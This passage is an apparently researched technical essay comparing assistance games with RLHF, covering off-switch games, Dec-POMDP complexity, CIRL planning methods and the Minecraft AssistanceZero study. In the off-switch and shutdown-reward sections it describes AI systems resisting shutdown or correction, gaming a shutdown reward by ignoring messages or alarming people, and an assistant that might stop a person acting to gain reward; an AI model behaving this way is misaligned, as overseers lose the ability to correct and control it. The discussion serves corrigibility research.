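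Russell also argued that a slightly wrong goal need not be a disaster. If maximising it gives people 99.9% of what the true goal would have given them, they are probably far better off than they would be on their own. That is true, but Russell is measuring the error by its result. A reward function that is wrong about only one response in a thousand can still lead to a terrible policy, as the example of the dangerous response shows. Yudkowsky expects this more damaging kind of error from any rule that people currently know how to write down.

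The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than a list of all human preferences, and that a correct rule could produce an AI that does what people want. He objects that such an AI wouldn't let people switch it off or edit the rule, so a mistake in the rule would be permanent. Hadfield-Menell agreed on AXRP that a system which had resolved its uncertainty by correct inference wouldn't need an off switch. Shah similarly thinks that an AI with correct beliefs and nothing left to learn would already know that people don't want it to kill them.

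Hadfield-Menell also pointed out that the robot's uncertainty need not disappear, because preferences can drift. Suppose the robot is certain today that an action is good, but thinks there is a 1% chance each day that Alice's tastes change and make it bad. Without new evidence, its confidence falls below 80% after 23 days, and it defers to the fallible Alice again. The robot does this only if its model includes drift. Even then, a robot that watches her closely may always stay above 80% confidence and so never defer. Hadfield-Menell suspected that it is probably a mistake to build systems that behave almost like fully rational agents.

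According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct. The results on human models favour Yudkowsky here, because they include several ways an assistant can become more confident in a wrong goal as it observes more. They don't show how harmful the wrong goal would be in a realistic system.

### When each knows something the other doesn't

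A robot may also act without asking when its beliefs are right and the person makes no mistakes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant with code for deleting some files. Only the person knows which of two versions of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

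| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code. Someone with version 1.0 expects a payoff of −1 from running it and refuses, while someone with version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees, so the average payoff is 1. The best pair of policies raises this average to 1.75. The assistant runs legacy code at once, which is worth 1 on average, and waits only when the code is modern. The person can then infer from the wait that the code is modern, and lets it run only if they have version 2.0.

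The assistant acts alone partly so that the person can learn something from its questions. If it could tell the person which type of code it had, the person would allow exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. If it can send only a limited message, giving it more messages to choose from can make it defer less.

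Giving the person more information can also make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the person sees only the first digit of the version number, and the average is 1. When the person sees the full number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. The extra information makes it more valuable to ask the person about the other type, and the question is clear only if the assistant doesn't ask about both.

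By definition, the best pair of policies gives the person the highest average payoff, but this is only reassuring if the payoffs include everything the person cares about. If the person minds a program running without permission, for example, the payoff table has to include that. Garber and colleagues warn that payoff functions often can't express all of a person's preferences, so designers may have to choose between a higher payoff and an assistant that defers. Their model has a single round and no payoff penalty for giving feedback, and they leave open how often such cases occur in practice.

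### Training a model to accept correction

In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan worried about robots that calculate whether to defer, and hoped for one that stops when told even if it thinks stopping is a bad idea. RLHF can train this behaviour directly if annotators compare responses to an instruction to stop and choose the ones that comply. The reward model then gives compliance a high score, so the policy doesn't have to infer that the user is right. A robot trained this way could leave the cherries alone at Alice's first "stop", even if it was sure that stopping was a mistake.

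In the off-switch game, if the robot's 95% confidence is justified, always waiting for the fallible person scores 1.5 less per decision than acting without waiting (7.5 against 9). If the robot's actions are actually good only 40% of the time, always waiting scores 4 more (2 against −2). If these are the only two possibilities, always waiting is the better policy when the second has a probability above 27%. A designer with little faith in the robot's inference should therefore accept some loss of usefulness.

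RLHF does not guarantee that trained behaviour will carry over to new situations. For example, annotators may compare many chats in which a user says "stop", and the model may later work as an agent and find a note in a log file with an instruction to end a job. Policies that behave identically in the chats can respond to the note in completely different ways. Developers can add comparisons of such cases in the next round, but only after they have thought of them or seen a model handle them badly. The situations where stopping matters most may be rare and hard to simulate in training.

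Carey's difficulty with rewarding shutdown can also return. Suppose training gives an agent 1 for finishing a task and $b$ for stopping when told. If $b$ is 0.5, an agent that avoids reading its messages until the task is done scores higher than one that reads them and stops. If $b$ is 1.5, the agent does best by alarming someone into telling it to stop. Raters can mark both tricks down if they see the whole episode, but may miss them if they see only a summary. A policy trained by RLHF doesn't necessarily plan around its reward like this, but training can still reinforce either trick if the agent happens to try it and scores well.

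For now, developers can switch a model off without its cooperation. OpenAI did this when it withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o and replaced the model on its own servers. Developers can do the same with an assistant built as an assistance game. This kind of switch resembles Carey's separate module, and it works as long as the system can't interfere with it and someone notices in time that it's needed.

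## The cost of computing a solution to the joint game

The kitchen and off-switch games are small enough to solve by hand. In larger games, finding the best pair of policies can take an enormous amount of computation, mainly because the two players know different things.

### Two players who see different things

A single planner that sees the whole state can solve its problem fairly easily by working backwards from the last step and storing the best achievable value for each state. With 1,000 states, five actions and ten steps, it compares 50,000 values.

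If part of the state is hidden, the planner works with a belief instead. The belief summarises everything the planner has seen, so the planner can still choose the best action for each history separately.

When two players each see something different, the best action can't be chosen for each history separately. Suppose only Alice, in the pantry, can see which fruit has gone off, and only the robot can see that the oven is faulty. The robot's best action depends on what Alice will do, which depends on what she thinks the robot has seen, and so on. Each player's choice after one history therefore has to fit the other's choices after every history the other might have had.

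Researchers call this problem a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) shows how hard it is to solve when there are fewer steps than states. In the table, an MDP (Markov decision process) is the problem of a planner who sees the whole state, and "complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class.

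| Problem | Who sees what | Complexity | Time for exact methods in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | one player sees everything | P-complete | polynomial |
| POMDP | one player sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | exponential |
| Dec-POMDP | two or more players see different parts | NEXP-complete | probably doubly exponential |

There is a proof that Dec-POMDPs have no polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists expect the same is true of POMDPs, but nobody has proved it. Doubly exponential growth is also far faster than exponential growth. For example, $2^{10}$ is 1,024, while $2^{2^{10}}$ has 309 digits.

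The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The game picks two squares from a huge grid and shows each player the position of one. Without talking, each player names a tile for their square, and they lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling. The players can be sure of never losing a point only if they have a valid tiling of the whole grid. A short game can contain an enormous puzzle, because about 80 steps are enough to describe two squares in a grid of a trillion squares.

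Many cooperative problems are easier than this. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identified classes of problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P, including some in which the players pursue a definite goal and don't affect each other's surroundings. Letting the players communicate could improve their results, but it didn't change the worst-case complexity of any class Goldman and Zilberstein studied.

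### A coordinator who does not know the goal

In an assistance game, the only private information is the person's θ, which stays the same throughout. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to reduce the game to a POMDP with a single decision-maker.

Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that Alice and the robot both see, but doesn't know which filling she wants. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives Alice a *decision rule* δ, which lists an action for every possible filling. Alice looks up her own filling and does what the list says. The coordinator sees her action and rules out every filling for which the list named a different one:

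$$b'(\theta)\;\propto\;b(\theta)\,\mathbf 1\big[\delta(\theta)=a^H\big]$$

The next step begins with the new state of the kitchen and the new belief $b'$. If the robot starts with its usual belief of 50% apple, 30% blueberry and 20% cherry, the effect of Alice's action depends on the rule:

| Rule for Alice | What she fetches | Apple | Blueberry | Cherry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch flour, whatever the filling | flour | 50% | 30% | 20% |
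| Fetch cherries for cherry, otherwise flour | flour | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 |
| Fetch cherries for cherry, otherwise flour | cherries | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Fetch the fruit for the filling | apples | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The coordinator needs only the state of the world and the belief about θ to choose optimally, so there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot acts on those two things alone. Each hidden state of the POMDP combines a world state with a value of θ, so there are only $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ of them. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator would also have to account for each player's whole history of private observations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game.

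The reduced problem is much easier than a general Dec-POMDP, but it gives the coordinator far more choices at each step. A decision rule picks one human action for every goal, so there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules. With 5 human actions and 10 goals, that is $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million rules. The coordinator also picks the assistant's action, so if the assistant has 5 actions too, the coordinator has about 49 million options at each step. Each additional goal multiplies that number by five.

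The coordinator is also imaginary, and nobody can program a person to follow its rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the computed policies might still help train people to be better teachers.

### Removing the decision rules

Most of the 9.8 million rules are absurd, such as those that would send Alice for apples only when she wants cherry. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that skips the bad rules and is still guaranteed to find the best pair.

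The method builds *conditional plans* for the robot, starting from the last step. A conditional plan σ consists of an action $a^R$ and, for each action the person might take, a further plan to follow. For example, the robot might make the crust, then chop apples if Alice fetches apples, or ask her a question if she fetches flour.

Once σ is fixed, a person who knows θ can calculate the value $Q$ of each of her own actions, because she knows how the robot would respond. The best action for someone who wants apple doesn't depend on what someone who wants cherry would do. The planner can therefore choose an action for each goal separately:

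$$\max_{\delta}\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q\big(\delta(\theta);\theta,\sigma\big)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\max_{a^H}Q\big(a^H;\theta,\sigma\big)$$

With 10 goals and 5 human actions, the right-hand side requires 50 values of $Q$, and the planner never has to list the rules. A Bellman update calculates the value of acting now from the values one step later. In the modified version, the value of plan σ from $s=(x,\theta)$, where $x$ is the visible state, is

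$$\alpha_\sigma(s)=R(s)+\gamma\,\max_{a^H}\sum_{s'}T(s,a^H,a^R,s')\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

Here $v(a^H)$ is the plan that the robot follows after $a^H$. The method relies on Alice having full information. If the robot knew something that she didn't, she could not work out these values exactly.

Malik and colleagues proved that the update finds an optimal policy for the robot and reduces the time and memory needed for each planning step by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$. The update can also model a person who takes the robot's plan into account but sometimes picks the wrong action, if the maximum is replaced with an average over Boltzmann choices.

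They tested it on a cooking game in which both players prepare ingredients and only the person knows the recipe. With two ingredients, an exact planner took the following times:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
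| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard planner. Adding ingredients was harder for both methods than adding recipes. With three ingredients, the standard planner did not finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

The number of conditional plans still grows very quickly. Each plan must include a follow-up plan for every possible human action, so if there are $N$ plans for the remaining steps, there are $|A^R|\,N^{|A^H|}$ plans that begin one step earlier. With two ingredients and the option of waiting, each player has three actions, which makes 3 plans for one step, 81 for two and about 1.6 million for three. Adding a third ingredient raises the number of three-step plans to 4.4 trillion. The planner can discard plans that are never the best choice, but this may not remove enough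 of them.

Approximate planners can handle larger games because they examine only a sample of beliefs or possible futures. Malik and colleagues ran one such planner for an hour on games with five, six and seven ingredients. With the modified update, it reached the highest possible value in all three, while the standard version scored zero with five ingredients. One of the games they solved had about $10^{10}$ states.

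These planners still have to handle a list of goals, which may be very long. A wall of ten blocks, each made of one of five materials, has 9.8 million possible designs. The Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built has more than $10^{400}$ goals, far too many for any method that lists them. At the other extreme, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac can solve some games exactly with one round of reasoning about signals.

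### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

Two players might also learn a good pair of policies by playing together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives the first efficient algorithms guaranteed to do this in a game with many short rounds.

Suppose Alice and the robot make one dish a day for $T$ days. Each day Alice has a preference θ, which may differ from the day before. She makes one move, the robot sees it and responds, and both receive the same reward between 0 and 1. A human policy $\pi_H$ assigns a move to each preference, and an assistant policy $\pi_A$ assigns a response to each move. With 10 preferences, 5 moves and 5 responses, there are $5^{10}\times5^5$ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion.

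The paper measures the players' success by their *assistance regret*. This compares what they earned with a share α of what the best fixed pair would have earned on the same sequence of preferences:

$$R_T^\alpha=\alpha\,\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^T r\big(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}\big)-\sum_{t=1}^T r\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}\big)$$

The algorithms reach a share of $1-1/e$, about 63%, meaning that regret at this α grows more slowly than $T$. If the best pair would average 0.9 a day, the players' expected average is guaranteed to eventually reach at least about 0.57, and it may be higher.

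The robot's policy is like a menu with one response for each of Alice's moves, and Alice picks whichever item is best for her that day. A new item helps less when the menu already has good ones. Efficient methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns, and their guarantee for this kind of problem is $1-1/e$, or about 63%.

A better guarantee would require solving a hard problem. Suppose Alice can only ring a bell or tap the table, and she has six possible tastes. Dish A suits tastes 1, 2 and 3, dish B suits 4, 5 and 6, and dish C suits 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the robot assigns the most popular dish, C, to the bell, then the two dishes it assigns will suit at most five tastes, whichever dish it assigns to the tap. A and B together suit all six. The best pair is easy to find among three dishes, but with many dishes and signals, finding the best assignment is the maximum coverage problem.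 In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that guaranteeing more than a $1-1/e$ share of the best coverage is NP-hard.

The paper shows that any such problem can be written as an assistance game. It then proves that, unless RP = NP, no learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time per round can achieve a similar guarantee for a larger share. RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve if it is allowed to miss some "yes" answers but never to give a false "yes". Few computer scientists expect RP to equal NP.

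In the first pair of algorithms, Alice's side computes good pairs of policies and she plays her half. The robot learns from rewards which response works best after each of her moves. It has to adapt whenever Alice's side switches to a new pair, so her side switches only about $\sqrt T$ times, ignoring logarithms. A learner that has to follow $p$ changes has regret of about $\sqrt{Tp}$. With $p=\sqrt T$, this is $T^{3/4}$, the rate the paper proves.

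The second pair of algorithms reduces the rate to about $\sqrt T$, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The players agree on a code beforehand. When Alice's side switches, she makes a secret sequence of moves and then uses further moves to tell the robot its new policy, so the robot doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. With five moves, five responses and a million rounds, the secret sequence takes 18 moves and the new policy takes five more.

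Over a million rounds, $T^{3/4}$ corresponds to a loss of 3.2% per round and $\sqrt T$ to 0.1%. However, the full bounds also contain large factors for the numbers of actions, and a bound guarantees nothing while it exceeds the number of rounds. With five moves and five responses, and the unstated constants set to 1, the first bound exceeds the number of rounds until more than 200 billion have passed, and the second until about 80 million have. According to the paper, the dependence on the numbers of actions may be loose. Actual players could also learn much faster than the worst case.

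The model also differs from ordinary assistance. Each round is a single exchange, so there is no long task in which the robot gradually learns one goal, and the robot has no private information. The paper leaves longer tasks and private information for the robot to future work. The robot sees the reward after every round, which it never does in the standard game, so with a real user, someone would have to report that reward accurately. Alice also has to follow her half of the algorithm, which is a lot to ask of an ordinary user.

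The guarantee also holds only if the sequence of preferences is fixed before play starts. If preferences can react to what the players do, learning may fail altogether. Suppose Alice has five signals and six possible preferences, and the robot's only job is to name the right one. An adversary who knows how the players choose can always pick a preference that they communicate correctly at most half the time. The best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight would be right at least five sixths of the time, so the players score at least a third of a point per round less than that pair, however long they play. The guarantee doesn't cover a robot whose cooking changes Alice's tastes, even though no adversary is choosing them.

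### Fixing the human model

The usual shortcut is to compute a best response to a fixed human model, which reduces the robot's problem to an ordinary POMDP. The solver then doesn't have to search over decision rules, and the human model can be any program that gives the probability of each action, including a neural network fitted to recordings of people. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that treating other players as part of the environment is correct while their policies are fixed but incorrect when everyone is learning at once.

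Even with the shortcut, choosing the best way to help someone with a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete, and so hard in the worst case, even when the result of every action is certain. But some useful cases are much easier. Fern and Tadepalli's *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* studies assistants whose helpful actions a person accepts and whose unhelpful actions the person can easily ignore. There, an assistant that looks only one action ahead does almost as well as one that knows the goal. Its total regret is at most the entropy of the initial belief, which is 3.3 bits for ten equally likely goals.

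The shortcut gives up the person's ability to adapt to the robot. Malik and colleagues show the effect with two recipes, a sandwich (one meat, two bread) and a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). The robot starts with meat. A person who ignores the robot is equally likely to make any of the three ingredients if they want soup, and makes meat or bread if they want a sandwich. If they make bread, the robot's belief in the sandwich rises only from 50% to 60%. In the joint solution, the person makes tomatoes if they want soup. If they want a sandwich, they wait a turn, which would be wasteful if they were cooking alone. The robot can therefore identify the recipe immediately.

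In games with three ingredients, the joint solution always produced the right recipe. When the person acted as if alone and the robot responded as well as it could, the pair failed up to half the time.

Most of this loss came from the simulated person's behaviour. Malik and colleagues paired people and robots that had different expectations of each other, in a task with four possible recipes. A perfectly rational person who signalled got the right recipe every time, even with a robot that modelled the person as rational and acting alone. A robot that expected signals from a rational partner succeeded only 74% of the time with a rational person who sent none. So the shortcut may do less harm if real people adapt to the robot anyway. But when the robot modelled the person as noisy and acting alone, success with the signalling person fell to 75%.

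A pilot study with 12 participants gives a little evidence that people adapt. Each participant worked with two robots, one that used the joint solution and one that assumed the person acted alone, and knew which robot expected to be taught. The joint-solution robot did significantly better only in the hardest case, with five recipes, although ten participants preferred it. Malik and colleagues describe the study as very preliminary.

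Developers could bring adaptation back by computing the robot's best response, then the person's best response to that robot, and repeating. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this as an approximate method, but it can get stuck. Suppose the right pie is worth 10, Alice always fetches flour first, and the robot always bakes apple, the most likely filling. Fetching fruit first would subtract 0.1. Alice gains nothing by fetching cherries because this robot would ignore them, and the robot gains nothing by planning to respond to cherries because Alice never fetches them. The pair averages 5, but could average 9.9 if both changed at once.

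### Comparing the costs with RLHF

The learn-then-optimise pipeline instead requires collecting human comparisons, training a reward model, and running reinforcement learning, which involves generating and scoring many responses. None of these steps computes a belief over goals. Once the reward is a single fixed function, the remaining problem is an MDP, the easiest of the three problems that Bernstein and colleagues compared.

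| | Learn-then-optimise pipeline | Best response to a human model | Best joint pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed from people | judgements of responses | data or a theory about how they act | the same, and a willingness to play their part |
| Needed before optimising | a reward model | a human model and a set of possible goals | a set of possible goals and a rule for how people choose |
| Problem to solve | MDP with a fixed reward | POMDP with θ hidden | Dec-POMDP that reduces to a POMDP |
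| When a new user arrives | the same reward applies | the belief starts again from the prior | the belief starts again from the prior |

In practice, the difference is smaller than the complexity classes imply. An MDP can be solved in time polynomial in its number of states, but for a language model each state is a text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. That is too many for an exact solution, so developers use reinforcement learning to find a policy that is good enough. They can approximate a solution to an assistance game in the same way, by training a neural network with simulated people.

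Training an AI on simulated assistance games requires a simulated person who acts throughout each game, whereas the usual RLHF pipeline needs only a score for each finished response. If a language model plays the person, it also has to generate each of the person's turns. Developers still need human data, since they have to find out how people behave before they can simulate them.

Keeping track of a belief takes much less computation than planning for how it might change. With ten goals, each update takes ten multiplications and a rescaling. For planning, if each player has five actions, there are 25 possible pairs of moves per step and about $10^{14}$ sequences of ten steps. A planner with a fixed reward doesn't plan for changes in belief, which is why the relearner in the kitchen with two crusts chose the sweet one.

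## An assistance game solved at scale: the Minecraft building experiment

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether a neural network can learn to play an assistance game with too many goals for an exact planner. The game is set in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. The assistant helps a player build a house but can't see the plan.

### From two kinds of fruit to 10^400 houses

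Earlier assistance games were tiny. In one by Woodward and colleagues, two players collected objects, such as lemons and plums, on a 5×5 grid, but only one player knew which kind to collect. Each player could move in four directions or stay put, and a game lasted ten steps. The right object scored 1 and the wrong one −1.

Woodward and colleagues trained the assistant together with a second network that stood in for the person, and the two learned to communicate through movement alone. When each of the stand-in's moves carried a penalty of 0.4, the stand-in moved very little and the assistant did most of the collecting. In another version, the players could see only neighbouring squares, and the assistant was given the target in half of the games. In the other half, it moved into the stand-in's view, which worked as a question, and the stand-in stepped closer if the assistant should collect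 the object.

Ten people then played 20 games alone and 20 with a trained assistant. The assistant raised their average score from 3.8 to 4.2, but it scored 4.6 with the network it had trained with. In 12% of the games with people, it collected the wrong fruit throughout. Without those games the average was 4.7, so the assistant coordinated well with people once it had worked out which fruit to collect. Woodward and colleagues think it had adapted too closely to its training partner. In one of their experiments, each pair of networks tended to open with a move in the same direction, and that direction differed between training runs.

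The Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG) is much larger:

| | Fruit game | MBAG |
|---|---|---|
| World | 5×5 squares | 11×10×10 blocks |
| Actions for each player | 5 | over 20,000 |
| Possible goals | 2 | about $10^{400}$ |
| Length of a game | 10 steps | up to 1,500 steps |

Most of the actions are ways of combining a position with a block type. A player can reach only nearby positions, so few of them are possible at any moment. The reward parameters θ are the plan of the house, and both players receive

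$$R=d(s,\theta)-d(s',\theta)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after their actions. The edit distance $d$ is the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current state into the planned house. A correct placement or removal earns 1, and an incorrect one loses 1.

The plans come from a collection of houses that people built in Minecraft when asked to build whatever house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some to fit the grid and kept a separate set for testing. Although $10^{400}$ plans are possible, the assistant trains on plans from this collection and can learn what houses usually look like. It needs to know little about the plan to help with some tasks, such as digging out the foundation, but a lot to add the final decorations.

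### Why PPO learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues kept the human model fixed, using a network that imitated recorded players. They first tried PPO, the algorithm familiar from RLHF, which plays many games and makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The table gives averages over 1,000 games with new houses, and each PPO change is added to the earlier ones.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
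|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, network with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, memory removed | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| PPO, reward only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| PPO, extra signal for the right block type | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO can easily build a house when it knows the plan, so the difficulty comes from the hidden goal. A placement that is right with probability $p$ has an expected immediate reward of $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 50%. Early in training, the assistant can't yet interpret the player's actions, so most of its placements are wrong. It learns mainly that building loses points, and ends up building almost nothing.

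The reward is also noisy because it includes points for the person's actions, which the assistant can influence only indirectly. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training this way no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

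The experiment also compared 21 PPO variants. The best built 7.2% of the house, and the worst set the house back by 14%. When the best variant was also trained to predict the plan, its share fell to 2.8%, so learning to predict the plan didn't teach the network to use the prediction.

### How AssistanceZero works

Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PPO struggled because it had to learn, from a noisy reward, to predict the goal and act on the prediction at the same time. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates these two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess and Go by combining a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*. This method simulates many possible continuations before choosing a move.

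AlphaZero can calculate the result of any move from the rules of the game. An assistant can't, because the reward and the person's next action depend on the hidden plan, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both. Its network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

| Head | What it predicts | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | how likely the assistant should be to take each action | the actions that the search favoured |
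| Value | the total future reward | the rewards that followed |
| Goal | the block type at each position in the plan | the true plan |
| Human action | the person's next action | what the simulated person did |

The goal head represents the assistant's belief as a probability for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 positions. This takes 11,000 numbers instead of one for each of $10^{400}$ possible houses. These probabilities are enough to calculate expected reward because the reward scores each block separately. The assistant's network learns to infer the plan from a player's actions by training on simulated games, where the training program has access to the plan, rather than by applying Bayes' rule with an explicit human model.

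During training the search runs 100 simulations before each move. At each point in a simulation, it picks the assistant action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a^R)+c\,\pi(a^R\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a^R)}$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $Q$ is the average result of trying the action (rescaled to between 0 and 1), $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and π is the probability the policy head gives it. The second term gives a bonus to actions that have a high policy probability and that the search has seldom tried. With $c=1$ and 100 tries in total, an action with a policy probability of 0.1 gets a bonus of 0.2 after four tries and 0.05 after nineteen.

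The search then draws a human action from the human action head and uses the goal head to estimate the reward. When it reaches a situation it hasn't explored, it uses the value head to estimate future reward and updates $Q$ for every action along the path. After all the simulations, the assistant usually takes the action the search tried most often.

Each simulated human action becomes part of the history, so the goal head can update its prediction later in the path. The search can therefore account for what the assistant will learn later, which the relearner in the kitchen could not do.

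The goal head tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from its earlier predictions. Removing this penalty reduced the share of the house that the assistant built from 25% to 18%, and removing the network's memory reduced it to about zero.

With the full method, the simulated person took 2.0 actions per percentage point of the house completed, compared with 2.8 when building alone. Turning off the search during testing made no difference, so the advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play. Extra computation in training may explain part of it. AssistanceZero trained on about 8.2 million game steps, with a search at each one, while the PPO assistants trained on about 4.9 million without search.

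### Which simulated person to train with

An assistant that is good at helping a simulated person may be bad at helping a real one. To build realistic human models, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped. A transparent blueprint showed the builders what to build, but the helper couldn't see it.

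They compared three kinds of human model. *Reward-based* models learn to build the house efficiently, by PPO or AlphaZero, and the PPO version approximates Boltzmann rationality. *Imitation* models learn to predict the next action from the recordings. *piKL* models combine the two approaches, using tree search to find rewarding actions but favouring those that are likely according to the imitation model. The imitation and piKL models each came in three versions, based on the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both, for a total of eight models. The table shows the versions based on both.

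| Human model | Prediction error, people alone | Prediction error, people with help | House built alone after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real players | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The prediction error is the *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual action. If these are natural logarithms, an error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15%, and an error of 12.23 to about one in 200,000.

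The reward-based models predict people badly and build much too fast. The imitation model predicts them best but builds too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate. The piKL model predicts almost as well and builds at about the right speed, which is partly why Laidlaw and colleagues chose its settings. A version closer to pure imitation predicted slightly better but had built only 36% of the house after five minutes.

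They trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight human models and tested it with all eight. The reward-based models produced the worst assistants, and the piKL models seemed to produce the best. For the remaining experiments, they used the piKL model that was based on all the sessions, because it predicted people well, built at a human pace and produced an assistant that also worked with other human models. As in Milli and Dragan's study, the model that predicted people best wasn't the most useful one for training.

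The piKL model plans as if the other player does nothing. The simulated person therefore doesn't choose actions in order to inform the assistant, although it may copy such habits from the assisted sessions. The assistant's policy is approximately a best response to this simulated person, but the two policies together may do worse than the best possible pair.

### The comparison with imitation, and sixteen players

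Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with two others based on how developers train language models. For the *pretrained* assistant, they had the imitation model build houses in 10,000 simulated games, removed the plans from the data and trained a network to predict the builder's actions. Like an autocomplete tool, this assistant acts when it predicts the person's next action with high confidence. For the *fine-tuned* assistant, they trained the network further to copy the experienced player who had helped in nine of the recorded sessions, trying 540 combinations of training settings.

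Sixteen people took part in a study of how the assistants worked with real players. Each built one house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with a human expert. The order of the four conditions varied because people get quicker with repetition. Nobody told the participants which assistant they had, and none of the assistants had seen the houses before.

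| Assistant | Built by the assistant, simulated games | Simulated person's actions | Helpfulness rating from real players, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 2.3% | 240 | not in the study |
| Fine-tuned | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The 90% confidence intervals for the ratings extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either way, so the AssistanceZero assistant was clearly more helpful than the fine-tuned one. Players also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with it than when they built alone. The study is small, but it tests whether a policy trained with a simulated person still works with real people, which simulations can't test. Recordings of only five people were enough to make that work here.

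Videos from Laidlaw and colleagues show some of what the assistant learned. In one, the assistant watches a player outline a foundation and then helps dig it out. In another, it has built the walls one block too high. The player breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps remove the rest. Participants were impressed by this kind of response, but the researchers didn't measure how often the assistant interpreted a correction correctly.

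### The missing RLHF baseline

Fine-tuning on demonstrations is only the first stage of RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train an assistant with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. One reason they give is that RLHF usually assumes a single agent, so standard techniques are difficult to apply with a second player. But they had already dealt with this for AssistanceZero by holding the human model fixed, which reduces the game to a single-agent POMDP. A learned reward could replace the true one in that POMDP.

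Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that RLHF for language models compares single responses. The equivalent in Minecraft would be comparing single actions, but more than half of the assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. That is a good reason not to compare single actions, but annotators could compare longer clips, as they did in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues themselves cite a 2024 paper by Shani and colleagues on learning from preferences over several turns.

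Their remaining reason is that fine-tuning alone often performs almost as well as RLHF in language models. But language models are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, while the Minecraft network was first trained on games simulated by one imitation model and then fine-tuned on nine sessions of expert help. Players rated the expert in the study 4.0 and the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, so nine sessions were probably too few to learn from by imitation.

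A fair RLHF baseline would still be hard to design. One that used PPO would probably fail, but this would reveal little about human feedback, because PPO did badly even with the true reward. Using a learned reward with AssistanceZero's search would be more informative, though the result would depend on whether the reward model was given the blueprint. If so, it could learn to count correct blocks, and the training would be almost the same as in the assistance game. Otherwise, it could learn only what makes a good house, or good help, on average.

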